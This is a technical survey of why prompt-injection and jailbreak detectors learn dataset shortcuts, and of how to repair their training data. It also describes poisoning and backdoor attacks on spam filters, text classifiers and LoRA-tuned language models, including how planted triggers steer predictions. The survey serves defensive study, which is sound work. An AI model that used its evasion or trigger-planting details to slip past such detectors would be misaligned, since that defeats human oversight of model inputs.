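Many systems use a classifier to screen a language model's input for jailbreaks, prompt injections and requests for harmful information. Developers train and test these detectors largely on a small pool of public datasets, and a detector can do far better on those datasets than on other prompts. For instance, a detector from the company deepset caught 59 of the 60 attacks in the test split of the company's own dataset and let through all 56 harmless prompts. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) tested the same detector on 418 harmless prompts from a new collection, and it flagged 332 of them.

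### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A detector of malicious prompts can learn to recognise the source of a text, much as a phishing classifier learned to treat "enron" as a sign of legitimate email. This shortcut works best when each dataset contains only one class, because anything that identifies the dataset then predicts the label. A random split hides the problem because the training and test sets contain texts from the same sources.

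In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues tested probes, which are detectors that work from a language model's internal state. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one malicious dataset. The probes scored near-perfectly on new texts from the same two datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests absent from training. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters or more did no better than those on much smaller models.

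The researchers asked three of the language models directly whether each request was harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on both sets. The probes had learned to use something other than harmfulness in the same models' internal states.

### Leaving one dataset out

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the tester trains a detector on all the source datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two of the datasets for this test because they used the same prompt, which left 17. Six contained only attacks, five only harmless text, and six both. The detectors were probes on four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

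Fomin measured performance mainly by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled texts at random into five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

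For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The share of pairs of malicious and benign prompts ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, and it fell most for the two smallest models.

Six of the datasets came with official test sets. The table shows the Llama probe's percentage accuracy on those test sets, and its accuracy on the same datasets when it had trained only on the other datasets. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

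| Dataset | Malicious share | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron (office email) | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The probe flagged 0.8% of Enron's harmless emails when its training data included Enron mail and 17.4% when it did not. A company that uses such a detector on its own mail is in the second situation, because the developer will not have trained the detector on that mail.

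Single-class datasets account for only part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless texts. A mixed dataset can also have artefacts, for example if its makers wrote the harmless half in a particular style.

Success on one dataset is also a poor predictor of success on another with similar attacks. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, but only 43% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, where the attacks are hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks, while the probe on the smallest model caught none.

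The headline AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors, so it falls if their scores are on different scales, even when each detector ranks its own texts well. This problem cannot affect the AUC within a single dataset, which ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six mixed datasets.

AUC can also stay high while a detector becomes unusable, because it does not depend on any particular threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless Enron emails. On full-length Wikipedia texts and government reports, its AUC stayed above 0.99, but at the same threshold the detector flagged 46.0% of the harmless Wikipedia texts and 83.9% of the harmless reports. The paper attributes these false positives to document length. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

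A tester should therefore choose one threshold in advance and report false alarms and missed attacks separately for each held-out dataset. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) do part of this in *Gate AI*, where they apply a single threshold to all 16 of their public benchmarks.

### Looking for features that depend on one dataset

Fomin then looked inside the models for the cause of the gap. A classifier trained to identify a text's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Information that identified a text's dataset was therefore easily available to the probes.

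This classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's internal state into a long list of features, ideally one for each recognisable concept. To find out which of these features a detector uses as shortcuts, Fomin defined the retention of a feature *j* as

*r*(*j*) = the minimum over all datasets *i* of [ *w*(*j*, without *i*) / *w*(*j*) ],

where *w*(*j*) is the feature's weight in a detector trained on all the datasets, and *w*(*j*, without *i*) is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. In an invented example, a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full detector. Its weight stays above 3.5 when most datasets are left out but drops to 0.8 without one email collection, so its retention is 0.8/4.0 = 0.2.

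Fomin marked features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it to 0.3 lowers the Llama figure to 14%, while moving it to 0.7 raises it to 56%. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious texts as in harmless ones, so ranking features by their link to the label would have made these six look like good evidence.

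However, low retention does not prove that a feature is accidental. Mosscap contained nearly all the password-extraction attacks, so a feature that correctly detects them could also lose its weight when Mosscap is left out. Six of the marked features depended on Mosscap.

Removing all 14 marked features from the Llama detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 point. Fomin thinks that other features made up for the loss, and does not claim that the marked features cause the gap. A developer therefore can't expect to repair a detector by deleting a short list of suspicious features. The detector may still rely on shortcuts, since the same information could be spread over many of the autoencoder's 131,072 features.

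### Seven fixes that failed

Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier work on new sources. The table shows how each method changed accuracy on the held-out datasets. The last method used Gemma and the others used Llama.

| Fix | How it works | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains the detector to use features from which a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
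| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions in the internal state that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Gives texts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the square root of size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack type | Balances the types of attack instead of the datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless texts, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
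| Removing marked features | Sets the 22 features marked for Gemma to zero | +0.7 |

The failure of subspace projection is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the larger loss from removing the chosen directions must come from what they contained. Removing them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of attacks hidden in emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

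Fomin concludes that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information identifying an attack. This is expected when a dataset contains only one kind of attack. For example, being from InjecAgent is almost the same property as having an instruction hidden in a tool's output, so a method that removes information about one also removes much of the information about the other.

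These results do not rule out the methods, because Fomin did not try every setting and the effects of domain-adversarial training on individual datasets varied widely between runs.

### Missing examples or misleading ones?

A detector can also fail on a new dataset without using any shortcut, because leaving a dataset out of training may remove the only examples of some type of attack. Akhi's experiments suggest that such gaps can greatly lower a detector's score. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates and trained a detector on most of them. It scored 100% on a random split, where 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, but 75.5% when the training data left out three types of attack, including instructions written in code.

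Quadrupling the training data or using a larger model made no clear difference. But adding 24 examples of the two main types of malicious prompt missing from the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those types and harmless prompts.

All 24 added examples were attacks, so the detector learned a new shortcut, which was to treat encoded text as malicious. Akhi tested it on encoded prompts in formats new to it, half of them malicious and half harmless. The added examples raised the share of attacks it caught from 23% to 96%, but cut the share of harmless prompts it passed from 92% to 9%. A test without harmless encoded prompts would have measured only the improvement.

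### Shortcuts that all the datasets share

Fomin points out that a leave-one-dataset-out test does not measure resistance to an attacker. The test uses texts that other people have already collected, while an attacker can write new texts and keep the ones that work. A security company reported in November 2025 that attackers can exploit imbalances in the training data of these detectors too.

Like other comparisons between datasets, the test misses any shortcut that all the datasets share. If "ignore" is common in every collection of attacks and rare in every collection of harmless text, its retention will be close to 1. To find such a shortcut, the tester needs harmless texts that contain the word.

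Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. To find these words, they ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and looked for those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words from the list, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. GPT-4o-mini then used the remaining 113 words to write 339 prompts, a third each with one, two and three of the words. The researchers reviewed all the prompts by hand.

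The table gives their results in per cent. The attacks and the other harmless prompts come from existing benchmarks.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
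| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a verdict | 13.3 | 9.2 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |

PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, so trigger words explain only part of their false alarms. The effect of trigger words is clearer in ProtectAI v2, whose false-alarm rate was three times as high on NotInject as on other harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed 72% of the attacks. It is a general safety classifier, and a prompt injection need not ask for anything such a classifier would label harmful.

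These detectors date from 2024 or earlier. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that newer general safety classifiers mostly flag less than 4% of NotInject, although one, Granite, flagged 10.6% of the prompts with three trigger words. As with Llama Guard 3, a low rate on this set does not show that a classifier can detect injections.

Probes have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues trained probes that reacted to trigger words and sentence structure, and these flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. More recently, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reported false-alarm rates of 29% to 42% on prompts that only sound harmful.

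*The Autonomy Tax* measures the same fault in language models trained to resist injections. A model trained with StruQ, one such defence, refused about 70% of harmless texts with trigger words, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. With another defence, SecAlign, the rate was 3% to 7% in ordinary contexts but 45% to 65% in texts about security. A tester who used only everyday examples would have missed most of SecAlign's false alarms.

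### Retraining on harmless uses of the words

Li and Liu's remedy starts by using the detector to find its own trigger words. They give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the detector flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless prompts that contain random combinations of the flagged tokens. Li and Liu add these prompts to the training data and retrain the detector from scratch.

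This cut false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the old detector on the new data reduced false alarms only to 31.9%. An earlier method for reducing shortcuts did almost as well on false alarms, at 13.3%, but caught only 65.5% of attacks.

Li and Liu had caused part of the original problem themselves. Before the remedy, they added 435 generated examples to the training data to cover attacks in rare formats, such as spreadsheet files. These examples helped the detector catch more attacks but raised its false alarm rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%, much as Akhi's 24 examples did for encoded text.

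The InjecGuard paper describes its model as 30.8% better than the best existing open model. This is a relative gain in average accuracy, from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points. *PIGuard*, the published version of the paper (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the gain as 30.4%.

The improvement on NotInject probably overstates what the remedy would achieve elsewhere, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test prompts and the extra training prompts from the same instructions. Shire and Kim (2026) show how much this can matter in *PIDS-Bench*, where they added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to a detector's training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on 600 harmless prompts written specially for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on 872 harmless prompts about similar subjects from public collections of conversations and instructions.

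Changing the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no clear difference to the second result. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either, because before the repair about a third of all these harmless prompts scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts from the public collections that used phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are" set off false alarms 59% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. The added prompts may have taught the detector what specially written examples look like rather than how people use suspicious words. Shire and Kim did not test whether adding prompts from the public collections would work better. Testers should check a repair on harmless text from a source that was not used to make it.

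More closely matched examples can help. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes that check the output of tools used by AI agents. The researchers added harmless examples that resembled the attacks in position or formatting. In applications that were also in the training data, this cut the outputs that a typical probe sent for a second check from 315,000 to 74,000 per million.

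Even a much lower false-positive rate can be too high, because attacks are rare. Shire and Kim's detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in its ordinary test set and had an F1 of 0.988. They calculate that if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only 7% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

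## Repairing the training data

When tests trace an evasion to an artefact, the developer can change the data and retrain the classifier. They can remove, reweight or edit examples, add new ones, or have a language model rewrite existing ones. Each of these changes weakens the link between a word and a label but can create new links elsewhere.

### Removing and reweighting examples

In the invented corpus of 10,000 messages, word A appears in 340 allowed messages and 60 blocked ones. The simplest repair is to delete 280 of those 340 allowed messages at random, which leaves 60 of each. The word's weight in a naive Bayes filter then changes from −1.73 to about −0.06, so an attacker gains almost nothing by adding the word to a message.

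But deleting a message also removes its other words, which can create a new shortcut. Suppose word D appears in 100 allowed and 100 blocked messages, and 85 of the allowed ones also contain A. The repair deletes about 70 of those 85, which leaves D in 30 allowed and 100 blocked messages. D's z-statistic rises from 0 to 5.8, above the threshold of 4.75, and the filter now treats D as a sign of spam. The filter would then wrongly flag some harmless mail that contains D, so the developer should rerun the ranking after each repair.

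Reweighting keeps every message but makes some count more than others in training. If each allowed message with A counts 0.59 times and each blocked one 3.33 times, both groups have a total weight of 200. Slight adjustments to the other 9,600 messages (1.03 for allowed, 0.97 for blocked) keep the two labels equal in total weight. Reweighting does less damage to D than deletion does. If none of D's blocked messages contain A, about 40% of D's weight is in allowed messages after reweighting, compared with 23% after deletion. However, the filter then depends heavily on 60 messages, and any wrong labels among them count more than three times as much as before.

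Neither method works if a word appears under only one label. In SNLI, the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times under "contradiction" and almost never under another label, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. Deleting examples to balance the labels would remove the phrase, so the model would never learn what it means. Gardner and colleagues give the same warning about "nobody".

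A developer can also filter the data without a list of words. Gardner and colleagues looked at SNLI examples that Dataset Cartography had marked as ambiguous because a model's confidence in the correct label varied during training. After balancing the labels, they compared these examples with a random sample of the same size, about a quarter of the dataset. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words with a significant link to a label, and even slight links were rarer. This is a good result for a method that doesn't require the developer to identify the artefacts first, but it discards about three quarters of the data.

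### Adding examples

The developer could instead add 280 blocked messages that contain A. Copying the 60 existing ones requires no new data, but it also multiplies all their other words, much as reweighting does. Collecting new ones is better but takes more work. Only 60 of the 5,000 blocked messages contain A, and at that rate the developer would have to look through more than 23,000 new spam messages to find 280. The new messages would also add other words to the training data.

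Adding messages from another source can introduce a new shortcut. The best measurements of this effect come from medical images. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups (patients with and without the disease at each hospital). In 47 of 108 cases, adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered worst-group accuracy, although half of the groups in the test came from that hospital.

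The likely cause is the shortcut that the pneumonia detector had learned, guessing the diagnosis partly by recognising the hospital. To remove the link between hospital and diagnosis, Compton and colleagues deleted healthy patients from one hospital until the disease was equally common at both. This improved the model in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, but in only 33 of those 45 did it then beat the model trained on a single hospital. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had not done harm, probably because it discarded data.

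Text classifiers can easily recognise the source of a text, as the detectors of malicious prompts did. A developer who adds spam from a new source should therefore add legitimate mail from the same source, in similar proportions. Recruiting more annotators can also help. Gardner and colleagues reason that the writing habits of individual annotators tend to cancel out in a larger group, but that habits they all pick up from the same instructions do not.

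### How far to balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every word, rather than just one, would still leave some artefacts in the data, and that balancing it further would eventually leave nothing to learn.

They illustrate the first problem with four tiny reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so the dataset is balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still get every review right by memorising the pairs, but it will then probably misjudge "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good". To prevent this, the developer would have to balance pairs of words, then longer combinations.

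The second problem is that balancing combinations of features can remove the signal the classifier needs to learn. For example, if each input consists of two switches and the label is 1 only when exactly one is on, neither switch predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding each combination again with the opposite label, after which no model can learn the rule. In general, balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the artefacts but keep the signal.

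They also doubt that full balance is desirable. People rely on default meanings when context is limited, for instance by assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on fully balanced data would have no such defaults. One of their suggestions is to let models abstain when the context is insufficient. An email filter could do this by sending doubtful messages to a separate folder.

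Their evidence that balancing has failed in practice is weaker. They point to datasets whose makers filtered out examples that were easy for the models of the time. Scores on one of these, HellaSwag, rose from 47% to 93% within a few years. Newer models may have found subtler artefacts, but they may also have become better at the task.

Joshi and colleagues reply that the effect of balancing the data depends on whether a feature is irrelevant to the label, like a film title, or necessary but not sufficient for determining it, like a negation. Balancing should make a model's predictions independent of the title, but it can't make them independent of negation, because sentences with and without a negation pose different problems.

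To test this, they used one feature of each type in MNLI. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to or removed from the end of hypotheses. The necessary feature was the overlap between the two sentences. For each feature, they split the sentence pairs into two groups by its value, balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa-large on one group, and tested it on the other. Accuracy was similar on both groups for the exclamation marks but not for overlap. A model trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially those labelled "entailment", although overlap did not predict the label in its training data.

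This is because the two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, the model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while with low overlap it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels does not supply the second kind of knowledge, so the model also needs more difficult examples.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a simple probe could recover each feature from the model's internal state. After balancing, the score for exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for overlap hardly changed (3.5 to 3.6). A developer who checks a repair this way could wrongly conclude that balancing had failed for overlap, because even a good model has to represent that feature.

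The test covered only one feature of each type, and the irrelevant one was artificial. Still, the result is useful for security, because balancing works best on irrelevant words, which are the ones attackers can add most freely. A developer can start with the irrelevant words at the top of the ranking and leave the rest unbalanced, which avoids most of Schwartz and Stanovsky's second problem. Their first problem remains, because an attacker may still find a combination of words that nobody balanced.

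### Editing examples

The simplest edit is to insert A into 280 blocked messages that lack it. A then appears in 340 messages under each label, and no other word's count changes. This suits irrelevant words, though a classifier could learn that A is suspicious when it appears out of place. The edit also leaves the attacker free to use other words on their list.

Edits that change the label can weaken many artefacts at once. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. Suppose a share *p* of the texts with some word are allowed, and an editor changes each text a little but leaves that word in place. If a share *s* of the edits change the true label, the share of allowed texts among the edited ones is

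*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*.

When *s* is one half, the result is one half for any *p*, so the editor does not need to know that word A is an artefact. For A, the editor would turn 170 of the 340 allowed messages into ones that deserve blocking and 30 of the 60 blocked messages into harmless ones, which gives 200 of each.

Gardner and colleagues' full result also covers edits that add or remove the word. The edited data are free of the artefact only if the original data were, half the edits change the label, or every edit adds the word where it is missing and removes it where it is present. The last condition is absurd for language, since meeting it for every word would mean adding every missing word to every text. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent and that whether the label changes does not depend on which words change. Gardner and colleagues call these assumptions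 very strong and treat the result as a guideline.

Two existing sets of edits fit the formula well. In edited yes/no questions from BoolQ, the median word had an *s* of 0.43, and almost all the significant links between words and labels disappeared. In edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, so *s* was 1, and the artefacts were about as strong as before. This is because when *s* is 1, a word that appears in 340 allowed and 60 blocked texts ends up in 60 allowed and 340 blocked texts, which reverses its link to the label without weakening it.

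Reversed links are still useful if the developer keeps the originals, because the two sets together contain 400 texts of each kind. This is the idea behind counterfactual augmentation, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton proposed in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They asked crowd workers to change each text as little as possible so that its label changed, then trained a model on both the original and edited texts. Words that the workers did not change no longer predict the label, so the model should learn from the words they changed.

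*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that this method can lead a model to overlook genuine signals that the edits leave unchanged. If a worker makes "the two children are eating" false by replacing "eating" with "drinking", the model learns to rely on the verb. The word "two" appears under both labels and so looks irrelevant, and the model may miss the error when another sentence says "three children". Joshi and He prove that, in a simplified linear model, editing can be worse than leaving the data unedited if the edits cover less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

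They then trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 SNLI pairs. One set contained only unedited pairs, while each of the others contained 700 unedited pairs and 700 edited versions of them. The table shows accuracy in per cent on pairs that workers had edited in different ways.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
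| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved performance on that type and worsened it on the others. Mixing several types in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI. But the crowd workers' edits were not varied enough, and they beat ordinary SNLI examples on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. They also did little for stronger models. BERT scored 60.2% with the edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa fell from 73.8% to 70.0% with them.

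The edits strengthened a known artefact, the link between negation and the label "contradiction", because many workers made a statement false by adding a negation. Accuracy on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. A developer who tested only for the artefact that prompted the repair could miss this. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the general problem "myopia", and *PairCFR* (2024) tries to make the same pairs more useful by changing how the model trains on them.

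Language models have made such edits much cheaper. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI* used GPT-5 mini to edit SNLI pairs that contained one of the 20 phrases most strongly linked to a label. Only the premise was changed, so that the same hypothesis, still containing the phrase, now had a different correct label. Two language models judged each edit, and discarding those on which they disagreed left 14,631 edited pairs. The model was trained on these pairs, their originals and an equal number of other SNLI pairs, newly drawn each round so that it would keep its ability to do the ordinary task.

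The model labelled both the original and the edited version correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. The gain is probably smaller on other text, because the same pipeline produced both the training and the test edits. The method also needs a second text to change. A spam filter classifies a single message, so the editor has to change the label by editing the message that contains the suspicious phrase.

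### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can also rewrite texts while keeping their labels. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) does this without a list of known artefacts. It represents each text by how distinctive its words are and where they appear, then selects the texts that differ most from the other class. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes several new versions of each, and a separate session checks that the label still fits. The version most like the other class replaces the original, and the process repeats until the two classes resemble each other.

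They tested this on the fact-checking dataset FEVER and compared it with CrossAug, which adds generated pairs of claims and evidence. The table shows percentage accuracy on the ordinary test set and on an adversarial one designed to make the usual shortcuts useless.

| Training data | BERT: ordinary | BERT: adversarial | RoBERTa: ordinary | RoBERTa: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.9 | 64.1 | 90.1 | 67.0 |
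| With CrossAug | 90.3 | 63.6 | 91.0 | 67.0 |
| Rewritten by RAZOR | 88.7 | 66.7 | 90.5 | 69.2 |

CrossAug brought no improvement on the adversarial test set, though it looks like the better repair on the ordinary one. RAZOR gained between two and three points on the adversarial set, only slightly more than the reported variation in its results. When Yang and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, rewriting raised BERT's accuracy from 70.2% to 74.1% and RoBERTa's from 85.4% to 86.5%.

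According to the paper's abstract, RAZOR halves the number of bias-related terms. In the experiment on 500 claims, though, rewriting removed between 36% and 40% of the occurrences of "no" and "not". BERT and RoBERTa still scored more than 20 points lower on the adversarial test than on the ordinary one.

Rewriting can also introduce phrases that the language model uses often. If the model rewrites more allowed messages than blocked ones, these phrases become signs of an allowed message. The developer can limit this by rewriting the same share of each class, and can check for it by ranking the words in the rewritten texts separately.

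*CoBA* (2025) aims to counter several artefacts at once. It uses a language model to break each text into short statements that link two things, and then to build new texts from those statements. The paper also reports that data generated to correct one model's biases may not help another model. This fits the finding that BERT and RoBERTa learned different shortcuts from the same training set.

Another approach, described in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), leaves the training data unchanged and edits the shortcut in each incoming text. This avoids retraining, but someone has to know the shortcut, and a language model has to process every message. Its theory assumes that the edit changes nothing else in the text, and that incoming texts differ from the training data only in the link between the shortcut and the label. An attacker who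 also changes other parts of the message breaks the second assumption.

### Regularities that an attacker planted

The artefacts described so far are accidental, but an attacker who can add training examples can create them deliberately. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that this was easy to do with the spam filter SpamBayes. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on its incoming mail and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker fills these messages with words common in legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and starts blocking the organisation's legitimate mail.

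Attack messages that each contained 90,000 common words from Usenet made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they were only 1% of the training messages. That percentage understates the size of the attack because the messages were so long. At 2% of the training messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the other mail combined.

An attacker who wants to block one specific message, such as a competitor's bid, can use far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. Each word of the target message had a 30% chance of being included. The attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targeted messages.

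Their best defence measured the harm that each new message did. They trained small filters with and without the message, and rejected it if including it caused many more mistakes on a set of known messages. This caught every message in the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack, because that attack affected only a future message that was not in the test set. They also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each retraining. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all spam was then classified as "unsure".

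Word counts can also find some planted regularities. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) added a trigger to 20% of the training texts in several datasets and gave those texts the label an attacker wanted. They then calculated z-statistics for words and grammatical patterns, and deleted every text that contained an extreme outlier. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label. The last column is for a model trained on clean data, which also makes some of these errors.

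| Texts | Trigger | No defence | After filtering | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Rare words | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| Offensive language | A sentence | 100% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| Offensive language | A grammatical pattern | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| News topics | Rare words | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| News topics | A sentence | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| News topics | A grammatical pattern | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

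The filter almost completely removed the effect of inserted words and sentences. In the last row, it found about 93% of the poisoned texts but did not reduce the trigger's effect, because the model could still learn the trigger from the rest, which made up under 2% of the training data. The share of poisoned texts removed is therefore a poor measure of a filter's success, so the developer has to retrain the model and test the trigger again.

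The filter also discarded up to 38% of the clean texts, though this lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average. *BFClass* (2021) found that medium-frequency trigger words were the hardest to clean up, because many harmless training texts also contain them.

More recent models can be just as easy to control. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, which adapts a language model by training a small number of added parameters. They inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class. They then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, regardless of class.

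| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

A single date thus determined at least about 98% of the predictions. This was an extreme case, since an attacker could rarely alter every text in a class. When the researchers altered only half of the class, they measured how much accuracy improved when the planted tokens were present and pointed to the correct label. With insertions making up 10% of each text, accuracy on film reviews rose by about 1 to 20 points, depending on the model and the number of added parameters. This measure understates the risk for accurate models, because a model already right 95% of the time can improve by at most 5 points.

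Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that no existing checker or preprocessing step could clean the data. Paraphrasing the texts with language models came closest, cutting the attack's success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. It removed leftover web-page code and stray punctuation but tended to keep names and dates, which look like part of the content. In eight tests where more than 75% of the planted tokens survived paraphrasing, the attack succeeded 62% to 85% of the time.

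A word ranking would easily find a name that appears in every text of one class, but it could miss dates that differ from text to text. The developer should therefore count dates, names and numbers by group, as with synonyms.

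## Training the classifier to rely less on shortcuts

A developer can also leave the training data as they are and change how the classifier learns from them. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all the training texts, which rewards any shortcut that works on most of them. Most alternatives give more influence to the texts where the shortcut fails, while others adjust only the last stage of the model.

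### Letting a weak model take the shortcut

In a method called product of experts, the developer first trains a weak model that can use only the suspected shortcut, such as the presence of certain words. The main classifier then trains together with this weak model. For each text *x* and label *l*, training multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

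P(*l* | *x*) = P_main(*l* | *x*) × P_weak(*l* | *x*) / (sum of the same product over all labels).

The loss is the negative log of this combined probability for the correct label. After training, the developer discards the weak model and uses the main classifier alone.

Word A from the invented spam corpus shows why this works. It appears in 340 allowed messages and 60 blocked ones. Suppose the main classifier still gives each label a probability of 50%. In ordinary training, each message pushes the classifier towards the correct label with a force equal to one minus the probability the classifier gives that label, which is 0.5 here. The allowed messages containing A push with a total force of 170 and the blocked ones with 30, so the classifier learns that A is a sign of an allowed message.

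A weak model that sees only word A gives these messages an 85% chance of being allowed, so the combined probability of "allowed" is already 85%. Each of the 340 allowed messages therefore contributes a gradient of only 0.15 towards allowing, while each of the 60 blocked messages contributes 0.85 towards blocking. Both totals are 51, so they cancel, and these messages don't lead the classifier to give A any weight.

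If the weak model can use real evidence, the main classifier will learn to rely less on that evidence as well as on the shortcut. To prevent this, the developer usually has to identify the shortcut, or at least the part of the input that contains it. In natural language inference, for example, the weak model can be shown only the hypothesis.

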